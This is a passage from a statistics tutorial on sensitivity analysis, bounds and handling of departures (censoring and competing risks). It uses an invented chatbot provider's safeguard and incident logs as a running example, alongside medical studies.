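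Λ is also hard to judge because it depends on what else the provider recorded, and the epidemiologist James Robins pointed out that recording more can even increase it. Suppose 500 users with new accounts are in distress and each has a 50% chance of adopting the safeguard, while the chance is just under 20% for other users with new accounts and 60% for users with old accounts. If the provider records neither age nor distress, no user's true odds differ from the estimated 2/3 by more than a factor of about 2.7. Once it records account age, the estimated odds for users with new accounts fall to 1/4. The distressed users' true odds of 1 are four times that, so Λ rises from about 2.7 to 4 even though less is hidden.

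Bonvini and Kennedy (2020) note in *Sensitivity Analysis via the Proportion of Unmeasured Confounding* that a study that adjusted for many confounders can look more fragile than one that adjusted for none.

For these reasons, a benchmark does not limit how strong hidden selection could be. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that a benchmark implies no bound without a strong assumption that the hidden factor resembles the recorded ones. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warns against using benchmarks to rule out confounding. Benchmarking can underestimate the bias even when the analyst is right about how a hidden factor compares with a recorded one, as an example in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) shows.

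Baitairian and colleagues tested benchmarking on simulated data with five recorded traits and two hidden ones. The median benchmark was 3.8, 3.8 and 3.9 when the true Λ was 5, 8 and 20. The recorded traits were unrelated to the hidden ones in these simulations, so the benchmark probably could not have done better. Replacing logistic regression with random forests lowered the median to about 2.5, a larger change than raising the true Λ from 5 to 20 produced.

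With ten recorded traits and a true Λ of 8, the benchmark's median rose to 8.5. They conclude that benchmarking can work well when many traits are available and the adoption model is right. The close match looks more like luck, because the benchmark hadn't changed with the true strength when there were five traits. It would probably have been about 8.5 with a true Λ of 20 as well.

### Measuring what the logs miss

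A more useful approach is to name particular hidden factors and try to measure them. Intent is an obvious one, because a user who plans to ask for dangerous information has a reason to leave a refusal policy off. Distress could work in either direction, since a bad week might lead someone to switch a safeguard on or to ignore it. Use of other services also matters, because someone who takes risky requests to another company's chatbot will have few incidents in this provider's logs, whatever the settings.

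A survey at time zero could measure some of the hidden selection. Suppose 6% of adopters and 9% of non-adopters report severe distress. Distressed users' odds of adopting are then 2,400 to 5,400, which is two thirds of the estimated odds, so Λ for distress is 1.5.

If the provider also tracks incidents among the survey respondents, it can estimate how strongly distress predicts them. Suppose distressed non-adopters have a 10% risk and other non-adopters about 1.2%. The imbalance in distress then accounts for 0.03 × 0.088, or about 0.0026, of the raw difference of 0.010. This result is much more specific than a benchmark, but a survey of 2,000 non-adopters would include only about 18 incidents among distressed people. Users with harmful intentions are also unlikely to admit them.

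#### Outcomes the safeguard can't affect

The provider can also look for an event that has the same hidden causes as incidents but that the safeguard can't affect. Epidemiologists call this a negative control outcome. In a study of flu vaccination, one example is hospital admission for injury. The vaccine doesn't prevent injuries, so if vaccinated people have fewer of them than unvaccinated people, the groups must differ in some other way. For a refusal policy, the provider might count account takeovers through reused passwords, which careless users probably suffer more often.

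Suppose 1.5% of adopters and 2.1% of non-adopters lose control of an account this way. Since the true effect is zero, Λ must be at least 1.4 to explain the difference. Kallus and Zhou proposed this approach, and Baitairian and colleagues turned it into an algorithm that calculates this minimum Λ for several control outcomes and takes the highest.

The control outcome gives only a minimum for Λ, so it can count against the safeguard but not in its favour. A minimum above 2 would put the provider's finding in serious doubt. A minimum of 1.4 is compatible with the finding, but selection related to incidents could still be stronger than selection related to passwords.

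Good control outcomes are hard to find. The minimum will be too high if technical skill affects adoption and password habits but not incidents, and too low if distress affects adoption and incidents but not password habits. In the review's simulations, with a true Λ of 8, the median minimum was 4.0 for ideal controls, 5.0 for controls with an extra hidden cause, and 3.0 for controls that missed one.

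#### A small trial

A randomised trial on some users can provide a similar minimum for Λ. The provider raises Λ until the range from its logs includes the trial's result, allowing for sampling error. If a pilot found an effect of +0.005 and sampling error were negligible, Λ would have to be at least 1.43. The comparison requires the same safeguard and outcome in both data sets, and the same average effect among users with the same recorded traits. A pilot among volunteers might not meet the last condition.

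In the simulations, the estimates from both methods changed with the true strength of selection, unlike those from benchmarking, but they also depended on how closely the hidden traits were related to the outcome. With a true Λ of 8, the median estimate from trials was 1.0 when this relationship was weak and 7.0 when it was strong. The medians from negative controls were 1.5 and 8.5, so when the relationship was strong, what was meant to be a minimum for Λ was often too high.

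The low values are less worrying than they look, because a hidden trait that barely affects the outcome causes little bias. When the trait was weakly related to the outcome, 90% of the confidence intervals that ignored hidden selection still contained the true effect.

### Shares of variation explained

Hu and Westling describe hidden selection by how much it would improve predictions of both adoption and incidents. Their bounds on the survival difference at time t are

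θ(t) ± √(v × ψ(t) × τ)

- θ(t) is the observed difference after adjusting for recorded traits. With no recorded traits, it is +0.010 at day 90.
- ψ(t) is the variation in who is still free of incidents that the safeguard and the recorded traits leave unexplained. In a group with an incident-free share of S, this is S × (1 − S). Averaged over all users, it is 0.4 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0157.
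- τ is the average of 1/(e × (1 − e)), where e is a user's estimated probability of adopting. Here it is 1/(0.4 × 0.6) = 4.17. It is larger when some users are almost certain to adopt or not to adopt.
- v is the strength of hidden selection. It equals the incident share × the adoption share / (1 − the adoption share).

The incident share is the fraction of ψ(t) that the hidden factors would explain. The adoption share measures how much they would improve predictions of who adopts. If knowing them would raise τ from 4.17 to 5.21, the adoption share is 1 − 4.17/5.21, or 20%.

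The formula follows from two errors that the provider makes by ignoring hidden factors. The provider mispredicts each user's chance of an incident and gives the user the wrong weight in the comparison. The bias is the average product of these errors. Hu and Westling calculate the typical size of each error from the two shares, then assume the worst case, that the errors are perfectly correlated.

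In the invented data, the bounds reach zero when v is 0.010² / (0.0157 × 4.17), or about 0.0015. At that value of v, if the two shares are equal, each is about 3.8%, which Hu and Westling call the robustness value.

#### Why 3.8% is less fragile than it sounds

Rare incidents are mostly unpredictable, even for someone who knows every user's risk. Suppose half of all users have a trait that doubles their risk. Non-adopters would then have a risk of 1.33% or 2.67%, and adopters 0.67% or 1.33%. If the trait is equally common in both groups, it explains only about 0.2% of the remaining variation in incidents.

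With an incident share of 0.2%, the adoption share would have to be about 44% for the bounds to reach zero. That would happen if, for example, 11% of users with the trait adopted the safeguard and 69% of the others did. Even this wouldn't explain the data because, by Cornfield's reasoning, a trait that doubles the risk can produce a twofold difference between the groups only if every non-adopter has it and no adopter does. The formula overstates the danger here because the two errors can't be perfectly correlated.

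In the earlier example of a useless safeguard, the user's risk level is a sufficient trait. High-risk users had 11 times the risk of low-risk users, yet this difference explains only 2.6% of the variation in incidents. It explains 9.8% of the variation in adoption, which makes v 0.0028, nearly twice the breakdown value.

Robustness values are therefore hard to compare between outcomes or dates. At day 30, when fewer users have had an incident, the value is 2.2%, although the breakdown Λ is still about 2. A provider that plotted robustness values over time might wrongly conclude that its early results were more fragile.

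#### Account age again

Hu and Westling also benchmark against recorded traits, and they put one minus twice the adoption share in the denominator of v. Account age has an incident share of 0.08% and an adoption share of 20%.

| Measure | Benchmark for account age | Breakdown value after adjusting for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Λ | 2.67 | 1.55 |
| v | 0.00026 | 0.00056 |

A hidden factor as strong as account age could explain the remaining difference by the first measure but not by the second, under which the survival difference would still be between about +0.002 and +0.011. The measures disagree because Λ doesn't account for how weakly account age predicts incidents. The second comparison seems fairer, though it also assumes that hidden factors resemble a recorded one.

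#### Simulations

Hu and Westling tested their estimates on 1,000 simulated data sets at each of four sample sizes, from 500 to 5,000 people. Two hidden traits affected both treatment and survival, and about 60% of the censoring times fell before the last date. Bias was mostly indistinguishable from zero, and the 95% confidence intervals for single dates contained the bounds about 95% of the time. Their confidence bands for the whole curve contained it about as often or slightly more often.

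These results show that the bounds can be estimated accurately, but an analyst could still choose the wrong v. The simulated event was also common enough that most people would have had it by the last date. A provider with a 1% or 2% incident rate would need its own simulations, probably with many more users.

### A study of neck surgery

Hu and Westling applied the method to 1,547 patients with an aggressive cancer of the parotid, a salivary gland, and no clinical sign of spread to the lymph nodes of the neck. Some had surgery to remove those nodes as a precaution. After adjustment for recorded traits, one-year survival was 5.5 percentage points higher among patients who had this surgery than among those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.7).

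The robustness value was 3.2%. Only one recorded trait, a variable for the patient's other cancer treatment, had a benchmark above the corresponding v. However, hidden selection with shares of only 0.8% would have made the result statistically insignificant, and every recorded trait was stronger than that.

They also dropped random groups of the 16 recorded traits and found that hidden selection as strong as an average group of three could have reduced the estimated effect to zero. They conclude that changing the sign of the effect would take substantial confounding, but removing its significance would take only a little. "Substantial" seems generous, since a surgeon's unrecorded judgement of a patient's fitness could easily matter as much as three typical variables. The robustness value of 3.2% is close to the invented provider's 3.8%, but hidden factors could reach it more easily because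 death within a year of this diagnosis is far more common than an incident with a 1% or 2% probability.

Part of this fragility comes from assuming that the two errors are perfectly correlated. When Hu and Westling dropped eight traits at a time, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.52. Capping it at 0.52 raised the threshold for losing significance from 0.8% to 1.5%, and only three recorded traits were strong enough to cross the new threshold. But the cap is another assumption based on recorded traits. For a related method, *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) describes benchmarking the two strengths without assuming anything about how they align. That is safer when the provider knows little about the hidden factor.

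### Other ways to describe hidden selection

Some experts may find it easier to judge a survival curve than any of these parameters. Amoafo, Platz and Scharfstein (2024), in *Addressing the Influence of Unmeasured Confounding in Observational Studies with Time-to-Event Outcomes*, specify how the unseen outcomes differ from the observed ones. In the invented data, one parameter would multiply adopters' odds of an incident with the safeguard to give non-adopters' odds with it. A second would multiply non-adopters' odds without the safeguard to give adopters' odds without it. Setting the first to about 2 and the second to about 1/2 would make the survival difference zero. Each pair of values produces one pair of curves instead of a range.

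One study compared surgery with radiotherapy plus hormone treatment in 8,893 men with prostate cancer. Surgery appeared to raise five-year survival by 7 percentage points, but doctors tend to choose healthier men for it. To limit the parameters, the researchers used two other groups of patients, one at higher risk and one at lower risk. Survival in the higher-risk group should be worse than it would be if everyone in the study had surgery, and survival in the lower-risk group should be better than if everyone had radiotherapy.

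Within those limits, radiotherapy could be the better treatment. Assuming no hidden selection, the men who had radiotherapy would have had an estimated 93% five-year survival with surgery, and the men who had surgery would have had 86% with radiotherapy. Radiotherapy would be better if, for example, those figures were actually 81% and 93%. A urologist can judge whether 81% and 93% are believable. A provider could similarly use the curve for previously flagged users as a pessimistic limit on adopters' risk without the safeguard.

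The method assumes that each multiplier stays constant over time, which would be wrong if people adopted a safeguard during a brief crisis. Its estimates also rely on proportional hazards models for both events and censoring, so a provider that wants to avoid assuming proportional hazards would have to replace those models.

*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) mentions another option, Huang and Pimentel's variance-based model. This model limits how far the estimated weights can be from the correct ones overall, so a few extreme users affect it less than they affect Λ.

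Bonvini and Kennedy instead ask how many users hidden selection affects. They suppose that adoption is as good as random for most users with the same recorded traits, but that an unknown share, ε, may be subject to selection of any strength. This could suit a provider whose release schedule effectively randomised the default setting, if only a minority of users changed it. With no recorded traits, the bounds for the invented data are

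0.010 − 0.602ε to 0.010 + 0.398ε

When ε is 1, these are Manski's worst-case bounds. The lower bound reaches zero when ε is only 1.7%, because the bounds allow the affected users' unseen outcomes to be as extreme as possible.

A second parameter can rule out such extremes. Suppose the affected users' unseen risk is between 0.95% and 6% with the safeguard and between 1.9% and 7% without it. Hidden selection would then have to affect about a third of all users before the bounds included zero.

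These calculations assume that, among users with the same recorded traits, affected users are no more likely than others to adopt the safeguard or to have an incident. That may well be false for people who changed a default. Dropping the assumption can only widen the bounds, so a result that already looks fragile would be at least as fragile without it.

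## Handling users who leave before any incident is seen

Almost every calculation so far assumes that the provider can follow each user for the full 90 days. A refusal policy makes that unlikely, because people who don't get what they want may go elsewhere. Kireyev found that refusals by some models made users less likely to continue a conversation, and cites earlier research in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failure by a chatbot to make progress.

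Suppose that 20% of adopters and 10% of non-adopters in the invented data leave before day 90 without an incident, and that the number of logged incidents stays the same.

| By day 90 | Adopters | Non-adopters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had an incident on the service | 400 (1%) | 1,200 (2%) |
| Left without one | 8,000 (20%) | 6,000 (10%) |
| Stayed without one | 31,600 (79%) | 52,800 (88%) |

### Incidents on this service or incidents anywhere

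The provider has to decide whether it wants to know about incidents on its own service or incidents anywhere, and this choice matters more than any statistical technique.

For incidents on the service, leaving is a competing event, meaning that it makes a later incident there impossible, so no incidents are missing from the logs. By day 90, 99% of adopters and 98% of non-adopters have had no incident on the service. The raw difference is still +0.010, and the earlier bounds still apply.

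If the outcome is a user's first incident anywhere, including on other companies' chatbots, then leaving is a censoring event. Someone who left on day 30 may have had an incident with another company's chatbot on day 40, and the provider wouldn't know. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, define a censoring event as one that leaves the outcome of interest unknown, so whether a departure is censoring depends on which outcome the analysis studies.

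A safeguard can appear effective on the provider's own service just by driving risky users elsewhere. Suppose 800 adopters (2%) were going to have an incident whatever the chatbot told them. Refusals drive 400 of them to a competitor, and they have their incidents there. The provider logs the other 400, which is 1% of adopters and half the rate among non-adopters. If none of the non-adopters who left had an incident, the safeguard prevented no incidents. The +0.010 figure is correct for this service but is not evidence that the safeguard reduced harm.

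The same problem occurs in medicine. In a trial of oestrogen for prostate cancer, some men died of cardiovascular disease and so could not die of cancer. Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2026) point out in *Illustrating Implications of Misaligned Causal Questions and Statistics* that a treatment can seem to protect men from dying of prostate cancer because they die of something else first.

Recorded incidents can also rise because fewer users leave. According to *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer*, the fall in cardiovascular deaths may partly explain why the American cancer death rate was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s. Similarly, a provider that made its refusals friendlier might keep more of its risky users and log more incidents, even if no user's risk had risen.

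A provider that reports incidents on its own service should therefore also report departures. Young and colleagues also define a treatment's effect on the competing event, which here is leaving, and on whichever event comes first. In the changed example, adopters were 10 percentage points more likely to leave. At day 90, 79% of adopters were still on the service without an incident, compared with 88% of non-adopters.

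#### What would happen if nobody could leave

Analysts sometimes mark departures as censored and run standard survival software without realizing that this estimates, at best, how many incidents the service would have if nobody could leave. Kawahara and colleagues argue that researchers rarely want to know about that hypothetical. Researchers may instead want a separable effect, the effect of a modified treatment that acts on the event of interest but not on the competing event. For a refusal policy, the modified treatment could be a version that withholds the same information but is polite enough to drive nobody away.

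In their calculations, these two effects could differ substantially when competing events were common. The effects sometimes had opposite signs, but only when both were close to zero. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* lists another possible target, which here would be the effect on users who would stay with or without the safeguard. It recommends that analysts state which effect they mean.

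### Peterson's bounds

If the provider wants to know about incidents anywhere, it can start with the worst case. In 1976 the statistician Arthur Peterson derived bounds that make no assumption about why people leave. At one extreme, nobody who left had an incident by time t. At the other, everybody who left had one immediately. So

share with a logged incident ≤ true share with an incident ≤ share with a logged incident + share who left

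The true share of adopters who have an incident by day 90 is between 1% and 21%, so their incident-free share is between 0.79 and 0.99. The incident-free share of non-adopters is between 0.88 and 0.98. Even with no hidden selection, the raw difference (adopters minus non-adopters) could therefore be anywhere from 0.79 − 0.98 = −0.19 to 0.99 − 0.88 = +0.11.

Manski's worst-case bounds then allow any outcome for the users whom the provider never observed with the safeguard, or never observed without it:

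- S1(90) is between 0.4 × 0.79 = 0.316 and 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 = 0.996.
- S0(90) is between 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.528 and 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 = 0.988.

The survival difference is between −0.672 and +0.468, a width of 1.14. The extra 0.14 arises because 14% of all users left before any incident was seen, and their records no longer rule out any possible effect of the safeguard.

Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, note that Peterson's bounds are the tightest possible from the data alone, but usually too wide to be informative. They get narrower bounds by assuming a formula that links recorded traits to risk on one chosen day. The formula has to fit within Peterson's bounds for every combination of traits at once, which rules out many possible effects. The formula can differ from day to day, so they don't have to assume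 proportional hazards, but the result depends on choosing the right formula.

A simpler assumption is that no group's average unseen risk is above 5%, including the risk of users who left. The survival difference is then between −0.026 and +0.031. Without departures, the same 5% cap gave −0.022 to +0.028, so departures add little to the uncertainty from hidden selection.

They can still matter a great deal for the raw difference. Let a be the share of departed adopters who have an incident elsewhere by day 90, and b the same share for non-adopters. The raw difference is then

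0.010 − 0.20a + 0.10b

If b is zero, the whole apparent benefit disappears when a reaches 5%, as in the earlier example, where 400 of the 8,000 adopters who left had an incident elsewhere.

### Weighting the users who stay

The usual correction is the weighting described earlier. It divides each logged incident by the estimated chance that the user would still be on the service, so that users who stay also represent similar users who left.

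Suppose all departures happen on day 45. About 10,000 adopters were refused often before then, and half of them left, compared with a tenth of the other 30,000. After day 45, the often-refused users who stayed have 100 incidents, each counted as two to account for those who left, and the other users who stayed have 90, each counted as 1.11. Adding the 210 incidents from before day 45 gives about 510, so the adopters' estimated risk is 1.3% instead of the logged 1.0%.

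Unlike matching adopters with non-adopters, these weights can use events after time zero, such as refusals. A chatbot provider has records of such events, but Young and colleagues note that many trials measure patients' traits only at the start, so their analysts must assume that later changes in a patient's condition don't affect who drops out.

The weighting also requires some users in every group to stay. If everyone who is refused five times leaves, no remaining user can represent them. If very few stay, the estimate can be imprecise. In simulations by Kawahara and colleagues in which almost everyone in some group had the competing event, the variance of the weighted estimate was up to about 100 times that of an estimate designed for the separable effect.

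The main assumption is that, among users with the same recorded history, those who leave would have the same later risk as those who stay. For incidents anywhere, this could fail for two reasons:

- **Hidden differences.** A user who intends harm may be more likely both to leave after a refusal and to have an incident later. The number of refusals reveals only part of that intent.
- **A different service.** A departed user may switch to a chatbot without the safeguard. Weighting treats that person as if they still had it.

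The survival-curve bounds of Baitairian and colleagues share this weakness, because they assume that hidden factors don't affect who leaves. That assumption is doubtful for a refusal policy, since users who want what it refuses have the most reason to leave.

### Limiting the time between leaving and an incident

*Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* drops the assumption that leaving is unrelated to later risk. It bounds the average time to an event among patients with the same recorded traits, instead of the share who survive to a given date. Each patient's observed time ends at the event or at dropout, whichever comes first. The bounds on the average are

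lower bound = average observed time

upper bound = average observed time + share who drop out × cap on remaining time

The lower bound assumes that patients have the event as soon as they drop out. The cap is the longest they could go, on average, without the event after dropping out. In some lung cancer trials, for example, patients rarely lived more than two to five months after leaving, so the researchers suggest a cap of three months. Without such knowledge, an analyst can use the longest possible survival time minus the average time at dropout.

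The bounds with and without treatment combine in the same way as Manski's, so the width of the interval for the effect is the sum of the two groups' "share × cap" terms. The interval shrinks to a single value if nobody drops out.

#### Applying it to rare incidents

The provider can apply this method to incident-free days, counting no more than 90 per user. If departures and incidents happen at a steady rate, users who leave do so around day 44 on average, with about 46 of the 90 days left. The difference between adopters and non-adopters is then between −8.9 and +5.0 days per user, before any allowance for hidden selection, compared with 0.45 days when records were complete.

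Medical knowledge helps in cancer trials because it gives an upper limit on how long patients could live after dropping out. For a chatbot, an upper limit on the time to an incident would be almost useless, because most users who leave would go the remaining 46 days without one. The provider needs a lower limit on their incident-free time instead. If it can assume that users who leave spend at least 95% of their remaining days free of incidents, on average, the range for the delay becomes −0.02 to +0.68 days.

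#### Experiments

The researchers tested their bounds on more than 60 simulated data sets in which 20%, 40% or 60% of people dropped out. A hidden frailty made people die and drop out sooner. In one comparison, the true average effect was 24.1 units of time. Three existing methods that assume dropout is unrelated to survival gave estimates of 27.4, 27.4 and 39.5, and none of their 95% intervals contained the true effect. The new bounds ran from about 19 to 34. The existing methods also missed the true effect in the two other simulated settings, while the bounds contained it in both.

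The bounds are unreliable if the cap on average remaining time is too low. When the researchers set the cap to half the true average, the bounds contained the true effect 59% of the time. This rose to 83% with the cap at 80% of the true average, and to 100% with the cap at or above the true average. Bounds that used no knowledge of remaining survival also always contained the true effect, but they were more than twice as wide as those with the correct cap. An analyst should therefore set the cap at a cautious upper limit rather than a best guess.

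They also analysed a trial comparing the drug gefitinib with chemotherapy in 170 lung cancer patients, 64% of whom had no observed time of death. They looked for groups of patients whose lower bound showed a benefit, and set the longest possible survival time at 50 months. That limit isn't cautious if some patients live longer, so it is safer to read the results as bounds on survival time up to 50 months.

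#### Adding hidden selection

The main method assumes no hidden selection, but an appendix extends it with a sensitivity parameter that works like Λ. For the lower bound, the analyst shifts the observed times downward as far as the parameter allows. For the upper bound, the analyst shifts them upward, then adds the cap times the correspondingly adjusted share of users who drop out.

The extension handles departures and hidden selection together, as the provider needs. But the simulations don't test the two together, because the hidden frailty in them affects survival and dropout but not who gets the treatment.

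### A second sensitivity parameter for users who leave

For rare incidents, it is easier to compare the risk of users who leave with the risk of users who stay. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, define ρ as the event rate at a given moment among people who have already left, divided by the rate among people still under observation. Their method gives the usual Kaplan–Meier curve when ρ is 1, and Peterson's bounds when ρ is 0 or grows without limit.

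They applied it to 167 men with prostate cancer who had died of heart attacks, strokes or pulmonary embolisms, counting heart attacks as the event and the other deaths as censoring. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival at 51 months was 31%. Peterson's bounds were 17% and 43%, but limiting ρ to between 1/2 and 2 narrowed them to 26% and 36%.

Slud and Rubinstein also found that the Kaplan–Meier estimate is often close to the truth. In their calculations, it was noticeably wrong only when many people left and leaving was strongly related to risk. In one such case, where about two thirds of people left early and the riskiest left soonest, the estimate was 48% when true survival was 40%. The invented provider loses far fewer users, but it is looking for an effect of only one percentage point, so a much smaller error could change its conclusion.

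The provider could use ρ for departures and Λ for hidden selection. Suppose it believes that the safeguard halves a user's risk and that adopters who leave switch to a chatbot without it. Their risk would then double when they leave, so ρ would be 2 even if they had been no riskier than the adopters who stayed. If they had already been 1.5 times as risky, ρ would be 3. Non-adopters lose no safeguard by leaving, so the provider might set their ρ to 1.

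If departures and incidents each happen at a constant rate, ρ = 3 gives adopters a 90-day risk of 1.35%, counting incidents wherever they happen. The non-adopters' risk is 2.11%. The provider then applies Λ to these risks as before.

| ρ for adopters who left | Adopters' risk anywhere | Survival difference at Λ = 1 | Survival difference at Λ = 1.5 | Breakdown value of Λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
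| 1 | 1.12% | +0.0099 | +0.0038 to +0.0164 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.35% | +0.0076 | +0.0008 to +0.0145 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.57% | +0.0054 | −0.0022 to +0.0127 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.12% | about 0 | −0.0093 to +0.0083 | 1.0 |

With ρ = 3, the breakdown value of Λ falls from 2 to about 1.6, so weaker hidden selection could explain the result. With ρ = 10, departures alone could explain it. If the non-adopters who left also had a ρ of 3, the breakdown value would be about 1.7, because the extra incidents would then occur in both groups.

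The provider can't estimate ρ from its logs, because they don't show what happens to users after they leave. Slud and Rubinstein suggest choosing a range for ρ by comparing the known risk factors of people who left and people who stayed. The provider could compare moderation scores from each departing user's last week on the service with scores from the same week for users who stayed. It could also contact a random sample of departed users, although those who had an incident might be the least likely to reply.

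## Choosing between the approaches, adding sampling error and reporting the result

From the same four counts, the methods so far give the invented provider some ranges a hundred times wider than others. The methods rest on different assumptions and suit different questions. The table again assumes complete records, with nobody leaving early. Only the Γ row allows for sampling error.

| Method | Assumption | Result at day 90 | Question it suits |
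| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain comparison | No hidden selection | +0.010 | How do the two groups differ? |
| Worst-case bounds | None about selection | −0.592 to +0.408 | What do the logs alone rule out? |
| Cap on unseen risk | At most 5% in each group | −0.022 to +0.028 | How large could a benefit or harm be? |
| Direction of selection | No harm, and adopters are safer | 0 to +0.010 | Does the raw difference overstate the benefit? |
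| Pre-launch cohort | Stable risk and no harm | +0.003 to +0.015 | Did incidents fall after the launch? |
| Random invitations | No direct effect of the invitation, and no harm | +0.006 to +0.111 | Does offering the safeguard help? |
| Γ, matched pairs | Odds within a pair differ by at most Γ | Breakdown value 1.82 | Could selection explain the result if the safeguard did nothing? |
| Λ, all users | True and estimated odds differ by at most 1.5 | +0.0043 to +0.016, breakdown value 2 | How large is the effect on everyone? |
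| Shares of variation | Hidden factors explain equal shares of adoption and incidents | Breakdown value 3.8% | How well would hidden factors have to predict both? |

### Which method suits which data

Manski's approach is better when the provider knows the direction of selection. If a rule gives the safeguard to riskier users and they still have fewer incidents, +0.010 is a lower bound and the provider doesn't need to argue for a value of Λ. Otherwise the approach can't rank the two options without further information, as Manski acknowledged in a comment on Rosenbaum's *Choice as an Alternative to Control in Observational Studies* (1999).

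A pre-launch cohort or random invitations can supply that information. Rosenbaum also argued that carefully choosing which circumstances to study can greatly improve the evidence. For example, a provider might look for a week when a bug, rather than users' own choices, determined who had the safeguard.

Γ suits a provider that has already matched its users. Baitairian and colleagues also consider Rosenbaum's model more appropriate for matched cohorts. Λ is better for a claim about the size of the survival difference.

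The provider can also combine the two traditions by trusting the pre-launch cohort's figure of 0.981 for S0(90) and using Λ only to bound how non-adopters would have done with the safeguard. At Λ = 1.5 the range becomes +0.006 to +0.011, and the breakdown value rises from 2 to 2.5. I would try this first if I had a cohort from just before the launch, since it avoids the assumption that the safeguard never does harm.

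None of this helps much if the logs contain few comparable users. With detailed enough records, some users will have no counterpart in the other group. For this case, Lee and Weidner (2026), in *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations*, propose bounds that use only a few similar users at a time. The limiting cases are Manski's bounds, which use no similar users, and ordinary weighting, which puts no limit on the number. Their bounds assume no hidden selection, so they address the shortage of comparable users but not the problem that Λ addresses.

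### The dispute between the two traditions

Γ and Λ have no natural upper limit. Nothing in the logs makes 1.5 more reasonable than 3, so an analyst who wants a positive result can pick the smaller number. From the standpoint of Manski's approach, the chosen value looks like an arbitrary assumption presented as a measurement.

The analyst can report a breakdown value instead of picking, but to judge it, readers still need some idea of what a factor of 2 means among chatbot users. Imbens and Rubin (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Bounds*, call the size of the violation the key to any sensitivity analysis.

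The opposite objection is that worst-case bounds treat absurd cases the same as likely ones. The lower bound of −0.592 depends on every non-adopter having an incident with the safeguard, which nobody believes would happen.

Manski's side can answer that the bounds don't assign any probability to that case, and that anyone who finds it absurd can openly add an assumption that excludes it. That seems logically right. But with incidents this rare, the result then depends almost entirely on the added assumption, and "at most 5% unseen risk" is no easier to defend than "Λ is at most 1.5".

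The two approaches differ mostly in where they start. Imbens and Rubin describe them as working from opposite extremes and often reaching essentially the same results once the analyst allows for strong hidden selection.

### A scale with both extremes on it

*Identification of Treatment Effects under Conditional Partial Independence* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) introduced a parameter, c, that limits hidden selection in probabilities instead of odds. Because c is a difference between probabilities, it can't exceed 1, so it avoids the complaint that odds-based parameters have no upper limit.

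| c | Survival difference at day 90 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (no hidden selection) | +0.010 |
| 0.05 | +0.0070 to +0.013 |
| 0.10 | +0.0038 to +0.016 |
| 0.15 | 0 to +0.019 |
| 0.30 | −0.027 to +0.034 |
| 0.60 or more (Manski's bounds) | −0.592 to +0.408 |

The bounds widen slowly at first and then very quickly as c increases. Most of the widening toward Manski's bounds happens after c passes 0.30, when incident-prone users could have had almost no chance of adopting the safeguard.

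Masten and colleagues applied c to a US programme that guaranteed people a job for 9 to 18 months. In a randomised sample of 445 men, the programme raised yearly earnings by about $1,633. When they instead compared participants with men from a household survey, the estimate was $3,337. This larger estimate was more fragile, with a breakdown value of 0.037 compared with 0.082 for the randomised sample. Leaving out whether a man was Black changed the typical man's estimated probability of taking part by 0.053, which is more than the larger estimate's breakdown value.

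An earlier analysis by Imbens found the same survey comparison fairly robust, but it assumed normally distributed outcomes, the same effect for everyone and a single yes-or-no hidden trait. Masten and colleagues drop all three assumptions, and the result unsurprisingly looks less robust. A provider that gets a reassuring result from a sensitivity analysis should check how much it depends on assumptions like these.

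They also asked whether the programme was worth its cost, about $7,900 to $8,900 per man in the same dollars. On their point estimates, no amount of hidden selection made participants' average gain in earnings that large. Allowing for sampling error, a gain that large became possible only when c reached about 0.5 in the randomised sample and about 0.08 in the survey comparison. So a decision can be robust to hidden selection even when the sign of the effect isn't. If the invented safeguard annoyed so many users that it was worth having only with an effect of at least +0.030, Λ would have to reach 3 before an effect that large was consistent with the logs.

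### Adding sampling error to a range

Apart from Γ, these results treat the observed 1.0% and 2.0% as exact. Chance alone gives the raw difference a standard error of

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 40,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 60,000) ≈ 0.0008

The bounds have standard errors too. The lower bound for a given Λ is

0.02 × (0.6 + 0.4/Λ) − 0.01 × (0.4 + 0.6Λ)

At Λ = 1.5, this puts a weight of 0.87 on the non-adopters' risk and 1.3 on the adopters' risk. The standard error of the bound is again about 0.0008. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors from +0.0043 gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of about +0.003. As Λ increases, this limit falls to zero at about 1.82, compared with a breakdown value of 2.0 before accounting for sampling error. The matched pairs gave the same figure of 1.82 for Γ, with sampling error already included.

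#### Why 1.64 and not 1.96

An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, because the estimate could be too high or too low. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that a wide range needs a smaller extension, because the true effect can't be close to both ends. At Λ = 1.5 the ends are about 14 standard errors apart, so if the true effect is close to the lower end, there's essentially no chance that the estimated upper end falls below it. The whole 5% allowance for error can therefore go on one side, which requires only 1.64 standard errors. The analyst doesn't know which end the true effect is near, so both ends are extended by that amount. The resulting interval for the true effect is +0.003 to +0.017.

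An analyst might instead want to cover the entire range with 95% confidence, which is stricter. Masten and colleagues do this because a sensitivity analysis is about how the range itself changes. With 1.96 standard errors, the interval here becomes +0.0027 to +0.0176, so the choice barely matters for this provider.

The shortcut fails when the range is very narrow. At Λ = 1.01, using 1.64 would give an interval about 7% shorter than the ordinary one at Λ = 1, as if admitting a little hidden selection made the provider better informed. Imbens and Manski replace 1.64 with a number C that solves

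Φ(C + width / standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. C is 1.96 when the width is zero and falls towards 1.64 as the range widens. In the invented data it is about 1.81 at Λ = 1.01 and already 1.65 at Λ = 1.05.

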